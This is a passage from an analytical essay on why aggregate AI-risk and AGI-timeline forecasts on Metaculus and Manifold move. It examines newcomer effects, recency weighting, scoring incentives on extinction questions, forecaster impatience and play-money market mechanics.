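A median can't be split up in this way, because a newcomer's effect depends on where the incumbents' forecasts lie. But we can calculate the furthest that newcomers could move it. Suppose that n incumbents leave their forecasts alone and k newcomers all forecast below the old median. With equal weights, the new median can fall no lower than the ½(1 − k/n) quantile of the incumbents' forecasts. If the newcomers all forecast above the old median, the new one can rise no higher than the ½(1 + k/n) quantile. Once there are as many newcomers as incumbents, the incumbents' forecasts no longer limit how far the median can move.

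| Question | Period | Incumbents | Net newcomers | Furthest percentile of incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | March to April 2022 | 284 | 70 | 38th |
| Weakly general AI | April 2022 to spring 2023 | 354 | 393 | no limit |
| Near extinction given an AI catastrophe | December 2024 to September 2025 | 230 | 79 | 33rd |
| AI share of any catastrophe | August 2025 to June 2026 | 410 | 58 | 43rd |
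| Human extinction | January to October 2025 | 1,285 | about 515 | 30th or 70th |

In April 2022, 70 newcomers with early dates could therefore have moved the median to 2036 if 38% of the incumbents had already been at 2036 or earlier. That is far easier to believe than an average date of 2012. (The figure is approximate, because forecasters on date questions enter a range of probabilities over many years rather than a single date.)

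The near-extinction forecast on Metaculus fell from 57% with 230 forecasters to 30% with 309. For the median of 309 forecasts to be 30%, at least 155 must be at or below 30%. If nobody changed their mind and all 79 new forecasters were in that range, at least 76 of the original 230 (33%) must already have been there.

This is possible because forecasts varied widely, with the lower quartile at 15% in early 2025. If forecasts were spread evenly between that quartile and the median, about 78 to 82 of the 230 incumbents were already at 30% or below. Newcomers alone could then have caused the entire fall, but only if at least 73 of the 79 were also at 30% or below.

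Such a one-sided group of newcomers seems unlikely, though not impossible if they arrived together from a sceptical website or class. If two thirds of the newcomers had low forecasts, about 20 to 24 incumbents, only a tenth of the original crowd, would also have had to move from above 30% to below it. The most natural explanation is probably that the newcomers were moderately sceptical and a few incumbents changed their minds, which would make both sides of the argument partly right.

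The more recent fall in the AI share of catastrophes on Metaculus, from 28% to 25%, is easier to explain. By the same rough method, if no incumbent revised, about 50 of the 58 newcomers would have had to forecast 25% or less. If a handful of incumbents lowered their forecasts, far fewer newcomers would have had to forecast that low.

Recency weights loosen these limits a great deal. If the 79 newcomers to the near-extinction question made the 79 most recent forecasts, they held about 92% of the total weight. The newest 23 forecasts held half, so the people who made them could have kept the aggregate at or below 30% by forecasting in that range, even if the other 286 had all forecast 99%.

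Some incumbents will have revised or reaffirmed their forecasts during those months, so the newest forecasts won't all have come from newcomers. But that doesn't mean the aggregate moved because forecasters changed their minds. The weights let a small group set the aggregate, whether its members are newcomers or incumbents. Twenty-three incumbents with low forecasts could have done this by reaffirming numbers they had held since 2019.

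Changes in the crowd also make small movements in a forecast hard to interpret. A sidebar on a related question from Metaculus (2022) showed the near-extinction forecast at 26% with 299 forecasters, while the question's own page showed 30% with 309. If the ten extra people made the latest forecasts, their forecasts carried about a quarter of the weight and could easily account for the four-point difference.

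On the extinction question, by contrast, the crowd on jzima's page grew by about 500 in 2025, but the aggregate was 1% at both the start and end of the year. The newcomers could have moved an unweighted median as far as the incumbents' 70th percentile, probably around 5% or 6%, and a recency-weighted median further. Since the aggregate did not change, either the newcomers' forecasts were fairly similar to the incumbents', or the incumbents happened to revise in the opposite direction.

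The extinction question is the clearest case of a large influx of newcomers leaving a risk forecast unchanged, but newcomers may still have moved the forecasts on other questions. Even the extinction forecast dipped below 1% in July 2025, between the two readings. The incumbents' forecasts were also clustered at the low end, with half between 0.1% and 1%, so a newcomer who thought extinction very unlikely would give a similar forecast. On the near-extinction question, the incumbents' forecasts were spread across almost the whole range, so a similar imbalance among newcomers would move the median much further.

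### How much the level depends on who forecasts

Newcomers can shift an aggregate forecast only if they disagree with the existing forecasters, and groups of forecasters disagree about AI risk by very large factors. Samotsvety, a small group with strong forecasting records, published a forecast of 25% for an AI catastrophe. A reader asked how this could be compatible with the 2 to 2.5% on Metaculus, apparently from the Ragnarök questions.

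One person defended the higher number by replying that a single member of Samotsvety was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus community. That member scored slightly worse than the community at the moment questions resolved, but better when scores were averaged over the questions' lifetimes. A member of the group also argued for setting Metaculus aside because he guessed that under 20% of its AI forecasters had put in work comparable to reading Joseph Carlsmith's report on existential risk from AI. Both arguments are about whom to believe, but for the question of the crowd's composition, it matters more that careful people could differ by a factor of ten.

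Weighting forecasters by skill also changes the forecast on Metaculus. The community's forecasts imply a 12.16% chance that the population falls by more than 95%, compared with 3.66% for the skill-weighted forecasts. Different dates and extremising may explain part of that gap, but the aggregate could still move when the balance between experienced forecasters and everyone else changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a cleaner comparison, because two groups answered the same questions. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2.13%, and the AI experts' median was 12%.

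If nine people in a crowd forecast 2.13% for every one who forecasts 12%, the average is 3.1%. If the mix shifts to seven and three, the average rises to 5.1%, even though neither group has changed its forecast. This is roughly the same relative rise as in Besiroglu's skill-weighted series from early 2021 to September 2023. The example shows that a modest change in membership can look like a serious change of opinion, but it doesn't explain that series, which limited the influence of unproven newcomers.

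Forecasters on Metaculus choose which questions to answer, so each question draws a different group. A commenter on Tamay Besiroglu's post on catastrophic risks warned that this could make forecasts on related questions inconsistent. The extinction question is one of the best known on the site. The near-extinction question is conditional, obscure and unpleasant to think about, and has drawn about a sixth as many forecasters. People who take AI risk seriously enough to have an opinion on the near-extinction question are unlikely to be a random sample of those who answered the extinction question.

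Other pages give very different impressions of the danger. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the existential risk from AGI at 50% if it arrives between 2025 and 2030. On a separate question, they gave a 7% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. By October 2025, that forecast was 2%, based on predictions from 140 people. Existential risk includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control, so the numbers can be reconciled. But readers who take them all as the opinion of "the Metaculus community" are treating several small, overlapping groups as one.

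Selection can affect which arguments people hear as well as who forecasts. When Samotsvety (2023) changed its AGI forecasts, one reason it listed was that members had had more time to consider how much to worry about "selection effects" in the arguments they were exposed to. A new forecaster who follows a link from an alarming essay to Metaculus may have read only one side, and so may an existing forecaster who revises after reading the same essay.

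One way to avoid the problem of changing crowds is to track named individuals. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) does this because its author thinks an aggregate could move simply because different people took part, even if nobody revised. The chart covers people who gave at least two dated forecasts under roughly similar definitions of AGI.

A changed crowd is a particularly useful explanation for 2025, when Metaculus had its best-documented influx of forecasters. In a review of the year to February 2025, Metaculus reported over 3,000 forecasters in a contest with Alexander's blog and over 17,000 registrations for a contest with the investment firm Bridgewater, more than ten times the previous year's number. The site was setting daily records for new forecasters. Between February and August, the harder AGI question gained 242 forecasters, and its forecast date moved from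 April 2030 to July 2032.

Contest entrants who knew little about AI probably don't account for all of this shift, because the Metaculus incumbents probably moved to later dates as well. The chart shows several prominent people who were certainly not newcomers doing so over 2025, including the AI forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only one person, Benjamin Todd, moved to an earlier date. The chart can't show how much of the 27-month shift the incumbents account for, because some of its uncertainty ranges are guesses and its forecasts are rounded to four dates.

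Surveys of machine learning researchers provide an older precedent. Respondents in 2016 gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2058, and those in 2019 gave it the same chance by 2060. Because the respondents had changed, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also compared the answers of 49 people who had responded to the same wording in both years, and found that they too had moved to later dates. In both cases, the people who could be followed moved in the same direction as the aggregate, which is mild evidence against the idea that such movements usually come only from changes in the crowd. Neither case concerned the risk of catastrophe.

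### Whether newcomers bring information

A change of crowd might still make the forecast better. A commenter in the April 2022 discussion thought that old forecasters changing their predictions and new ones arriving were both informative. On a question open since 2019, some early forecasters may have made their predictions long before ChatGPT and never looked at the page again. Someone who joins in 2025 has at least seen what newer systems can do. If the aggregate moves because new forecasts replace neglected ones, forecasters have not changed their minds, but a reader could reasonably trust the new number more than the old one.

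Newcomers might also know more about the subject. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a much higher chance of AI catastrophe than the superforecasters did, so an influx of AI researchers would raise the aggregate, and their reasons would deserve attention. Another commenter noticed that some of the best performers in Alexander's forecasting contests, including Samotsvety and possibly Wildeford, gave higher risks than the average superforecaster, though a pattern based on two or three examples could easily be luck.

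Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found no correlation between the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts and the number of forecasters. The questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, enough that adding more does very little to average out individual errors. The main risk questions have long had more than 200, so newcomers are unlikely to improve those forecasts unless they know something that the existing forecasters don't.

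In another sample of 33 resolved AI questions, those with more predictions tended to have slightly less accurate forecasts. The correlation was 0.32, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the number of forecasters had almost no relation to accuracy. Popular questions may attract weaker forecasters, or people may revise their forecasts more often on hard questions.

Track records seem to matter more on AI than on other subjects. In March 2023, the Community Prediction's average Brier score on resolved AI questions was 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The skill-weighted aggregate scored 0.168. Across all subjects, the two scores were much closer, at 0.126 and 0.120. So on AI questions, Metaculus gained a lot by giving less weight to people without good records, including every newcomer. However, only about 50 AI questions had resolved by then, and none could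 test a forecast about 2100.

The commenter who defended newcomers was thinking of a real-money market, where a newcomer who disagrees with the price has to pay to move it, but making a first forecast on Metaculus is free.

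## Whether anyone has a reason to be accurate about 2100

A forecaster will probably die before a careless forecast about 2100 hurts their score. On a question that closes in three months, a careless forecast soon gets a bad score. But jzima's extinction question closes on 2 January 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead, and if humans do go extinct, nobody will be alive to receive a score.

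When the reward comes too late, forecasters have less reason to do research, think hard or revisit their numbers. A reward they can collect only if humanity survives gives them a motive to enter a lower probability of extinction than they believe.

### The joke about forecasting zero

In the summer of 2020, Linch, then one of the most active Metaculus users, listed reasons to distrust the site's forecasts of existential risk. Forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions and got almost no feedback. Metaculus accepted no forecasts below 1% or above 99% at the time, so people couldn't practise with very low probabilities. Linch also guessed that Metaculus users had read less about existential risk than the typical organiser of a local effective altruism group.

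Some users had joked about entering low numbers because they would get no score if everyone died. Linch hoped they were only joking. Another active user thought several of them meant it and cared more about feeling clever for gaming the system than about the consequences of a bad forecast.

A half-joking comment on Metaculus argued that the best strategy for forecasting human extinction by 2100 is to give the lowest probability possible, because that earns the most points if humanity survives, and nobody will care about the result if it doesn't.

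The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but forecasters gain little by misreporting their beliefs. If humanity survives, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 5% gets at most about 93 Baseline points for entering 5% and almost 100 for entering 0.1%, the current minimum. The gain is about 7 points, or 1.3 for someone who believes the chance is 1%. According to Metaculus, the median Baseline score for a yes-or-no question on the site was 17 in late 2023.

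Another forum user replied that these points are worth practically nothing, because a forecaster can enjoy them only if the forecaster is alive in 2100, Metaculus still exists, and the forecaster still cares. The user put the chances at about 1%, 6% and 15%, which multiply to roughly one in 10,000. That makes 7 points in 2100 worth less than a thousandth of a point today, so even the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh them. Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher, but even if it were 100 times as high, the 7 points would be worth less than a tenth of a point today.

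The same user conceded that the strategy might tempt people on shorter-term questions. They were also uneasy about discussing it in public, because doing so could teach it to forecasters who hadn't thought of it or suggest that everyone else was already using it.

Metaculus encourages people to forecast what they truly believe on questions where extinction biases the incentives, but its scoring can't reward them for doing so. If points in 2100 are worth too little to tempt anyone to lie, they also won't motivate anyone to spend an evening reading about AI before forecasting.

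### How far a lopsided reward should bend a forecast

A forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. Suppose the score counts with weight w if the event happens and with weight v if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster wants to maximise

p w ln q + (1 − p) v ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression with respect to q is pw/q − (1 − p)v/(1 − q). It is zero when

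q = pw / (pw + (1 − p)v).

The quadratic score, on which the Brier score is based, leads to the same report. The forecaster then minimises pw(1 − q)² + (1 − p)vq², which is lowest where pw(1 − q) = (1 − p)vq. Solving for q gives the formula above.

Only the ratio of w to v affects the answer. If the two are equal, the best report is the honest one.

| w/v | Best report for a belief of 5% | Best report for a belief of 10% |
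|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 14.3% |

On an extinction question, w is zero, so the forecaster's best report is zero, or 0.1% on Metaculus, whatever they believe.

The formula can also cover the reply that forecasters value accuracy for its own sake. If this adds c to the value of a point whether or not the event happens, w becomes w + c and v becomes v + c. If a point in 2100 is worth a ten-thousandth of a point today, then before adding c, w is 0 and v is 0.0001. With c at 0.01, someone who believes the probability is 10% should report 9.9%. The best report would fall to about 5% only if c fell to 0.0001.

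Someone that indifferent to accuracy would have little reason to forecast at all, unless they enjoyed outwitting the scoring system. That enjoyment is immediate, so the poor odds of collecting points in 2100 don't reduce it. In January 2025, about a quarter of the weight on the extinction question was at the minimum. Both people gaming the system and people who sincerely think extinction this century is very unlikely would enter that number.

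Scott Alexander considered the same objection in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Nobody can pay or congratulate a forecaster after extinction, so he asked whether this had biased the superforecasters downwards. He gave three reasons to doubt it:

- The organisers paid mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, and guesses about what other participants would say.
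- They were mainly asking people with good records for their honest impressions, and at some point one has to trust such people.
- The probabilities were too low to be worth manipulating. If humanity survives, that says almost nothing about whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast for extinction through AI.

If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.4% chance would beat one who gave it a 3% chance by less than 4 Baseline points.

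The tournament also allows a rough comparison with Metaculus. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, the same as the Metaculus aggregate. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which should make its number slightly higher. The domain experts' median was 6%. The superforecasters earned money for other forecasting tasks, while Metaculus users earned nothing, so the match is some evidence that the missing reward hasn't pulled the Metaculus number down very far. However, the superforecasters couldn't have collected a reward after extinction either.

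### Questions that can pay early

Forecasters have more reason to distort their forecasts when they will still care about the points by the time they receive them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a forecaster in the top 1% on the forecasting platform CSET-Foretell who admitted to thinking this way. The question was whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A Yes could come at any time and would earn a lot of points, but a No would take years, and by then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

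The scoring rule on CSET-Foretell and Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, made this worse. It averaged a person's Brier score over the time a question was open, so the first few days counted far more if the question resolved early. In Sempere and Lawsen's example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. A forecast for those two weeks counts fully if the event happens but only 2/52 as much if it doesn't, so someone who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score for that period by reporting 74%.

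They also describe a two-year question on which, they say, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% should enter 99.86%. That figure seems to be a mistake, because their own formula gives about 88%, but an incentive to enter even 88% would be absurd.

Sempere and Lawsen thought the crowd on Good Judgment Open started with too high a probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The rule would encourage this error. They didn't think anyone had done it on purpose. Forecasters could have picked up the habit by treating their scores as feedback.

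Metaculus avoids this flaw by scoring the time after an early resolution as zero. But people still learn their scores sooner when an event happens early. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, studied whether this alone can distort forecasts.

Their example is a best-of-three series in which Alice leads Bob by one game to nil. Alice can win the series in the second game, while Bob can't win it before the third, so a forecast that Alice will win can be proved right early but not wrong early. If the players are equally good, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the series. But under the quadratic score, a forecaster who values a reward after the second game 1.5 times as much as the same reward after the third does best by reporting 80%. If asked about Bob's chance, the same forecaster should report 20% instead of 25%.

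Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for questions about when something will happen. Impatient forecasters do best by overstating the chance that it happens before any given date. If an event is equally likely at every moment in a period, and a reward at the end of the period is worth about 37% of one at the start, the forecaster does best by reporting a 62% chance that it happens in the first half, although the true chance is 50%. As impatience grows without limit, the best forecast puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment.

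To see whether real forecasters behave like this, the researchers hand-sorted the 2,005 yes-or-no questions available from Metaculus in August 2024.

| When the answer can come | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | 775 | Will Republicans control the US Senate after the 2022 election? |
| Early if Yes | 798 | Will Emmanuel Macron dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term? |
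| Early if No | 197 | Will Germany win the 2018 World Cup? |
| Unclear, or early either way | 235 | Will Liverpool win the 2021–22 Premier League? |

The main comparison was between the two largest groups, fixed-date questions and questions that could come true early. It used about 216,000 forecasts by 202 people, each of whom had forecast on at least 40 questions of both kinds. When these people forecast 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but only 17.1% of the time on questions that could come true early. Forecasts on fixed-date questions were close to the true frequencies across most of the range, while forecasts on the other group were consistently too high.

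The two kinds of question also differ in topic. About a quarter of the forecasts on fixed-date questions concerned elections, compared with under 3% of the others, and people might be better at forecasting elections. So Hoga and Lehmann used 80 topic labels and gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were rare within each group, until the groups had a similar mix of topics. They also compared each person's forecasts on the two kinds of question, so that the gap couldn't come from different people choosing different questions. The gap hardly changed after these adjustments.

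With both adjustments, the average forecast for events with a true frequency of 30% was 32.9% if they had a fixed date and 36.4% if they could happen early. For a frequency of 70%, the forecasts were about 70% and 79%. The gap nearly disappears at low probabilities, which are more relevant to extinction. For a frequency of 10%, the fitted equations give about 14% for events with fixed dates and 15% for those that could happen early. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that forecasters overstate low probabilities of every kind, which could hide the effect of impatience.

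### Impatience or a mistaken belief

The forecasts could also be too high because people honestly expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann accept that their data can't fully separate a preference for early rewards from a cognitive bias that affects the same questions. But they point to the 197 questions that could only resolve early as No. Impatient forecasters should understate the probability of Yes on these, and the forecasts did tend to be too low. They think it implausible that a cognitive bias would change direction depending on which answer can resolve early.

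That depends on the bias. Someone who generally expects matters to be settled sooner than they are would overestimate the chances of both an early Yes and an early No. The 197 questions are also weak evidence, because most of them are about sports competitions and the pattern was less clear than in the main comparison.

Ordinary impatience also seems too weak to produce the main result. Take a question that runs for 118 days, with an event that would come about halfway through if it came at all. For someone who discounts rewards at 10% a year, w/v is less than 1.02, which turns a forecast of 32.9% into 33.2%. To turn it into 36.4%, points would have to lose about 60% of their value every year. Over 227 days, the figure is about 40%. (In Hoga and Lehmann's data, 118 days was the median time ahead and 227 the mean.)

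People may well be that impatient about points on a website. The Foretell user did not expect to care about theirs after five years. Hoga and Lehmann argue that the incentive is even stronger than their results suggest, because most people like to be honest and some don't know how the scoring works. But forecasters who sincerely expect too much change would produce the same gap even if they weren't impatient.

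People generally wait longer for the outcome after their first forecast on a question than after their last, so impatience should distort first forecasts more. Hoga and Lehmann fitted lines relating the frequency of events to the forecasts. In their robustness checks, the slope for early-occurring questions was lower by 0.124 with only first forecasts and by 0.115 with only last ones. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than either standard error. If the effect barely grows with the wait over months, it is hard to say how large it would be over 75 years.

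Hoga and Lehmann expect it to be larger for long-range forecasts, but most of the questions that could test this haven't resolved yet. The longest forecasts in their data covered about seven years, and only 3% of the forecasts on early-occurring questions were about AI.

Their preferred remedy is to ask whether something will have happened by a fixed date and to reward nobody until then. Metaculus has partly done this since late 2023 by keeping questions that resolve early in their original medal period. Without that rule, someone who forecasts 99% on ten five-year questions could look very accurate next week, when five have come true and resolved, even if the other five resolve No at the end of the five years.

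For forecasts about 2100, this remedy would replace one problem with the other. A person who foresaw a catastrophe in 2040 would have to wait another 60 years for any credit. The weights w and v would be equal for an event the forecaster survived, but both would be close to zero. (Some schemes instead pay people without waiting for the outcome.)

### What this implies for catastrophe and extinction

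If impatience causes the distortion, forecasters should overstate the probability of catastrophes they expect to survive and understate the probability of extinction. Hoga and Lehmann did not test this inference from the theory. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity in 2050, most forecasters who had predicted it would be alive to enjoy having been right, but those who predicted no such catastrophe could not be proved right until 2100. Nobody would be left to enjoy having correctly predicted extinction.

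The distortion could be large. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a reward in 2050 is worth about 4.5 times as much as the same reward in 2100. Someone who cares only about the reward and believes a catastrophe has a 10% chance should then report 33%.

Metaculus forecasts roughly fit this pattern. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that in the summer of 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of a similar event at 9%. Multiplying the odds by about 4.3 would turn 9% into 30%. On extinction, where impatience gives forecasters no reason to go high, the Metaculus and superforecaster medians were both about 1%.

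Alexander's explanation was that Metaculus is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk. That alone should have raised the extinction forecast too, but the extinction question has drawn about four times as many forecasters as the catastrophe question, so its crowd may be less worried. The incentive explanation works only if people respond to rewards that are almost worthless even in 2050. The two explanations fit the numbers about equally well, and the match with a 3% discount rate is probably a coincidence.

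The AI-share question, one of the conditional questions in the Ragnarök series, can resolve Yes or No only if there is a global catastrophe, so neither answer has to wait until 2100 and the difference in timing mostly disappears. However, forecasters may be less likely to survive an AI catastrophe than a pandemic or a nuclear war, which would give them a reason to forecast low.

The question about near extinction given an AI catastrophe is a stricter test of whether people follow the incentive. If survival is a matter of luck, a forecaster has at most a one in 20 chance of surviving an event that kills 95% of humanity. Suppose they have a one in two chance of surviving a lesser AI catastrophe. Then w/v is at most 0.1, and someone who follows the incentive and believes the probability is 50% would report no more than 9%. The Metaculus aggregate was 68% in October 2024. If forecasters were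 following the incentive, they would have to believe the probability was at least 95% to report that figure. It is much more plausible that most of them were ignoring the incentive.

### Whether weak incentives can produce a trend

Even a large distortion doesn't explain why a forecast moves. Dividing the best report by its complement gives q/(1 − q) = (w/v) × p/(1 − p), so the incentive multiplies the odds by a constant, which shifts the log-odds by ln(w/v). If forecasters become more worried, the distorted forecast rises with their beliefs.

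Suppose people's true belief rises from 5% to 10% while w/v stays at 0.2. Their forecasts rise from 1.0% to 2.2%. Both forecasts are far below what people believe, and the rise is only about one percentage point instead of five. But the proportional change is roughly right, because the forecasts slightly more than double when the belief doubles.

The same applies to forecasts that are too high. Alexander reported that Metaculus estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% in 2023. If incentives had inflated both numbers with a w/v of 1.5, the underlying beliefs would have been about 4% and 10.5%, still a rise to about two and a half times the earlier level.

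If w is zero and people follow the incentive fully, they all enter the minimum and stay there however alarmed they become, which hides any trend. The minimum itself can also hide changes. The extinction forecast was 1% in July 2019, and Linch's complaint a year later suggests that this was then the lowest number the site accepted. If so, at least half the weight was at the minimum. The aggregate was again 1% in January 2025, when people could go down to 0.1%, so the match doesn't show that opinion stayed the same. The July 2025 aggregate of 0.3% would have been impossible under the old limit.

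Incentives can explain a rise or fall only if they change or people start responding to them differently. The new scores that Metaculus introduced in November 2023 are an unlikely cause, because neither they nor the old points award anything for the extinction question before it resolves. According to Metaculus, the old points also rewarded forecasting on many questions, as the Baseline medals do. The skill-weighted estimate for an AI catastrophe had already doubled before the change.

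A shift in when people expect an AI catastrophe could change the incentives without any new rule. If people came to expect that any catastrophe would happen around 2040 instead of 2060, being right about a survivable one would be rewarded 20 years sooner. At a discount rate of 3%, w/v would rise from 3.3 to 6, and the best report for someone whose belief stays at 5% would rise from 15% to 24%. In 2022, forecasts of AGI did shift to earlier dates, before the risk estimates rose. In principle, earlier dates could have raised the risk forecasts even if nobody thought a catastrophe more likely, but only among people who cared about the points.

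Forecasters could also become more strategic. The near-extinction forecast fell from 68% in October 2024 to 30% in September 2025, as it would have if everyone had still believed 68% but had begun to respond to a w/v of 0.2. The same change should have lowered the extinction forecast from 1% to 0.2%. That forecast did fall to 0.3% in July 2025, but it was back at 1% by October, while the near-extinction forecast stayed low. There is also no known reason why hundreds of people would have discovered the strategy that year.

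A smaller group of strategists could still move a median. If a fifth of a crowd switches to the minimum and everyone else keeps their forecasts, the unweighted median falls to the 37.5th percentile of the remaining forecasts. Opinions on near extinction are spread out enough that this drop would be noticeable.

### Careless, stale and sociable forecasts

Weak incentives may matter more because people neglect their forecasts than because they forecast strategically. People who leave an outdated forecast on a short question lose points within months, but nobody loses anything before 2100 by leaving a 2019 forecast unchanged on a question about that year. Existing forecasters may therefore change their minds but not update their forecasts until a later year, when an email or a news story brings them back to the page. The chart would then show a real change of opinion later than it happened.

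People can also save effort by copying the crowd. Sempere and Lawsen write that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought someone who copied the community median without thinking could reach the site's top 100 within a few months under the points system of the time. They expected such people to update rarely, which makes an aggregate slow to react to news. On a question about 2100, a copier would wait a lifetime for points, but the crowd's number is still the easiest one to enter. Copying mostly keeps a forecast where it is, so it is more likely to delay a trend than to start one.

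Careless errors partly cancel out in a large crowd. They cancel less in the Community Prediction, where a few dozen recent forecasts can hold half the weight, and they won't cancel if everyone has just read the same alarming or reassuring article. A forecaster with nothing at stake has little reason to check whether the article was right.

Because the stakes are so small, social motives can also affect forecasts. If points in 2100 are worth a ten-thousandth of their face value today, someone who sincerely believes 5% but enters 10% expects to lose 2.4 points, which are worth only about 0.0002 points now. A wish to draw attention to AI risk, or to seem more level-headed than the people who worry about it, would easily outweigh that loss. Forecasts could then shift as such attitudes become more or less fashionable, without any new evidence about the danger.

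Reputation outside the platform can favour high forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann describe the "forecaster's dilemma", in which the public pays attention to forecasts mainly after a disaster, so that people who always predict calamity look skilful. They also suggest that experts may overstate risks because a failure they missed would damage them more than a false alarm. (Traders on Manifold face their own version of the problem, since they can't spend their winnings after extinction.)

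Signalling requires an audience, however, and the histograms on Metaculus show how many people chose each probability without naming them. Forecasters who want credit for their number have to announce it in a comment or elsewhere. Those who want to influence the public debate can do so anonymously by moving the aggregate, but one person has very little effect on an unweighted median of several hundred people's forecasts.

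Signalling can explain a forecast moving in either direction, so attributing a particular rise or fall to it requires separate evidence that forecasters' attitudes changed at that time. Alexander's suspicion about the mood on LessWrong in April 2022 is evidence of that kind, but it concerned the date of AGI rather than the risk of catastrophe.

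## What play-money prices add to reputation-scored forecasts

In June 2026, the Manifold price for AI wiping out humanity before 2100 was 14%. By then 814 people had traded in the market, according to its creator's listing page (Dillard, *Markets by James Dillard*). On Metaculus, 76 forecasters put the probability of nearly the same event at 2% in October 2025 (lbiii, 2024, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*).

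A Manifold price depends on how much mana each trader has and what they can earn by betting, as well as on how likely they think the event is. The payoffs in an extinction market are very unusual, so a price seven times as high as the Metaculus forecast may not mean that Manifold traders think the danger is seven times as great.

### What a trader can earn

At a price of 14%, a hundred YES shares cost about Ṁ14 and pay Ṁ100 if AI wipes out humanity. Nobody would be alive to spend that payout, so a buyer can profit only by reselling the shares. If the price rises to 20%, the shares sell for Ṁ20, a gain of 43%, but the new owner can also profit only by reselling them.

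If every trader cared only about mana, nobody would buy YES. The last holder's shares would be worthless, so nobody would want to be the last holder, and each earlier trader would then have no one to sell to. A price of 14% therefore requires some people who buy YES because they believe it, or who expect to sell to people who do.

A hundred NO shares cost Ṁ86 and pay Ṁ100 at the start of 2100 if the market resolves NO. Someone who bought them in mid-2026 and held them until then would earn about 0.2% a year. They could also sell early, for an 8% gain if the market's probability fell to 7%. But good traders have better uses for their mana. In a discussion on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a user with about Ṁ121,000 reported making around Ṁ4,000 a month, more than 3% of that balance.

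Sceptics will leave a high price for extinction by 2100 uncorrected because the payout is so distant. Suppose a trader is certain that humanity will survive and wants a return of 5% a year on their mana. A payout of Ṁ100 in 2100 is worth less than Ṁ3 to them now, so they won't buy NO and hold it until then unless the price of YES is above 97%.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* explains why this delay tends to raise prices that are below 50%. NO shares cost more than YES shares in such a market, so NO buyers have more mana tied up and lose more by waiting. In an extinction market, the price is also pushed down because a YES payout would be useless. There is no reason for the two distortions to cancel.

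*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) discusses a market that, roughly a year earlier, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at about 30%, and attributes that price to locked-up capital. A winning bet on NO would then have returned almost 6% a year. That is more than most savings accounts pay but less than the trader above was making, so the explanation is plausible. According to the essay, ordinary interest probably would not solve the problem even with real money. Interactive Brokers, for example, pays holders of its event contracts interest at half a percentage point below the US central bank's rate.

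### Loans and the changing value of mana

Manifold has tried to reduce the cost of waiting by lending traders back their own stakes. Under the rule in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, the site returns 1% of the mana still locked in a bet each day, free of interest, and the trader repays it when the market resolves. Half the stake comes back in 69 days and 97% in a year. (The 1% is only the speed of the loan, as a trader on Manifold pointed out, because nobody pays interest on it.)

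For someone who buys NO for Ṁ86, the total wait is equivalent to tying up the full stake for 100 days. In 2100 they repay the loan from their Ṁ100 payout and keep Ṁ14. If they could borrow without limit under this rule until then, their return would rise from 0.2% to almost 4% a year.

Loans reduce the cost of waiting but can't remove it. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a trader who discounts mana by 1% a day and bets Ṁ100 at fair odds on a coin flip that resolves in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to the trader without loans and −6.6 with them. Paying the trader 1% interest a day would bring that to −0.07.

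Manifold has repeatedly changed its loans and the value of mana. The last column of the table shows how each change should affect a low extinction price if nobody changes their mind, considering only the cost of holding NO.

| Date | Change | Expected effect on price |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | A new loan system returns some of each stake every week | down |
| around 1 May 2024 | Loans stop, and a dollar buys ten times as much mana | up |
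| by March 2025 | Selected markets offer cash prizes | unclear |
| by mid-2025 | Daily loans are available again | down |
| around New Year 2026 | Daily loans stop, and positions briefly earn 5% interest a year | unclear |
| January 2026 | Daily loans return with limits, and interest stops | unclear |

Manifold's *Why pivot* says the site made the 2024 changes because it wasn't working as a business and wanted to offer cash prizes, which required treating mana as a liability. Co-founder Austin Chen explained in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (2024) that the site had printed a lot of mana for bonuses and subsidies to get people to take part.

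After May 2024, a dollar bought ten times as much mana, while existing balances lost most of their value as charitable donations. This may have given newcomers more influence, because unless Manifold enlarged its pools to match, a newcomer with ten dollars could move a price much further than before.

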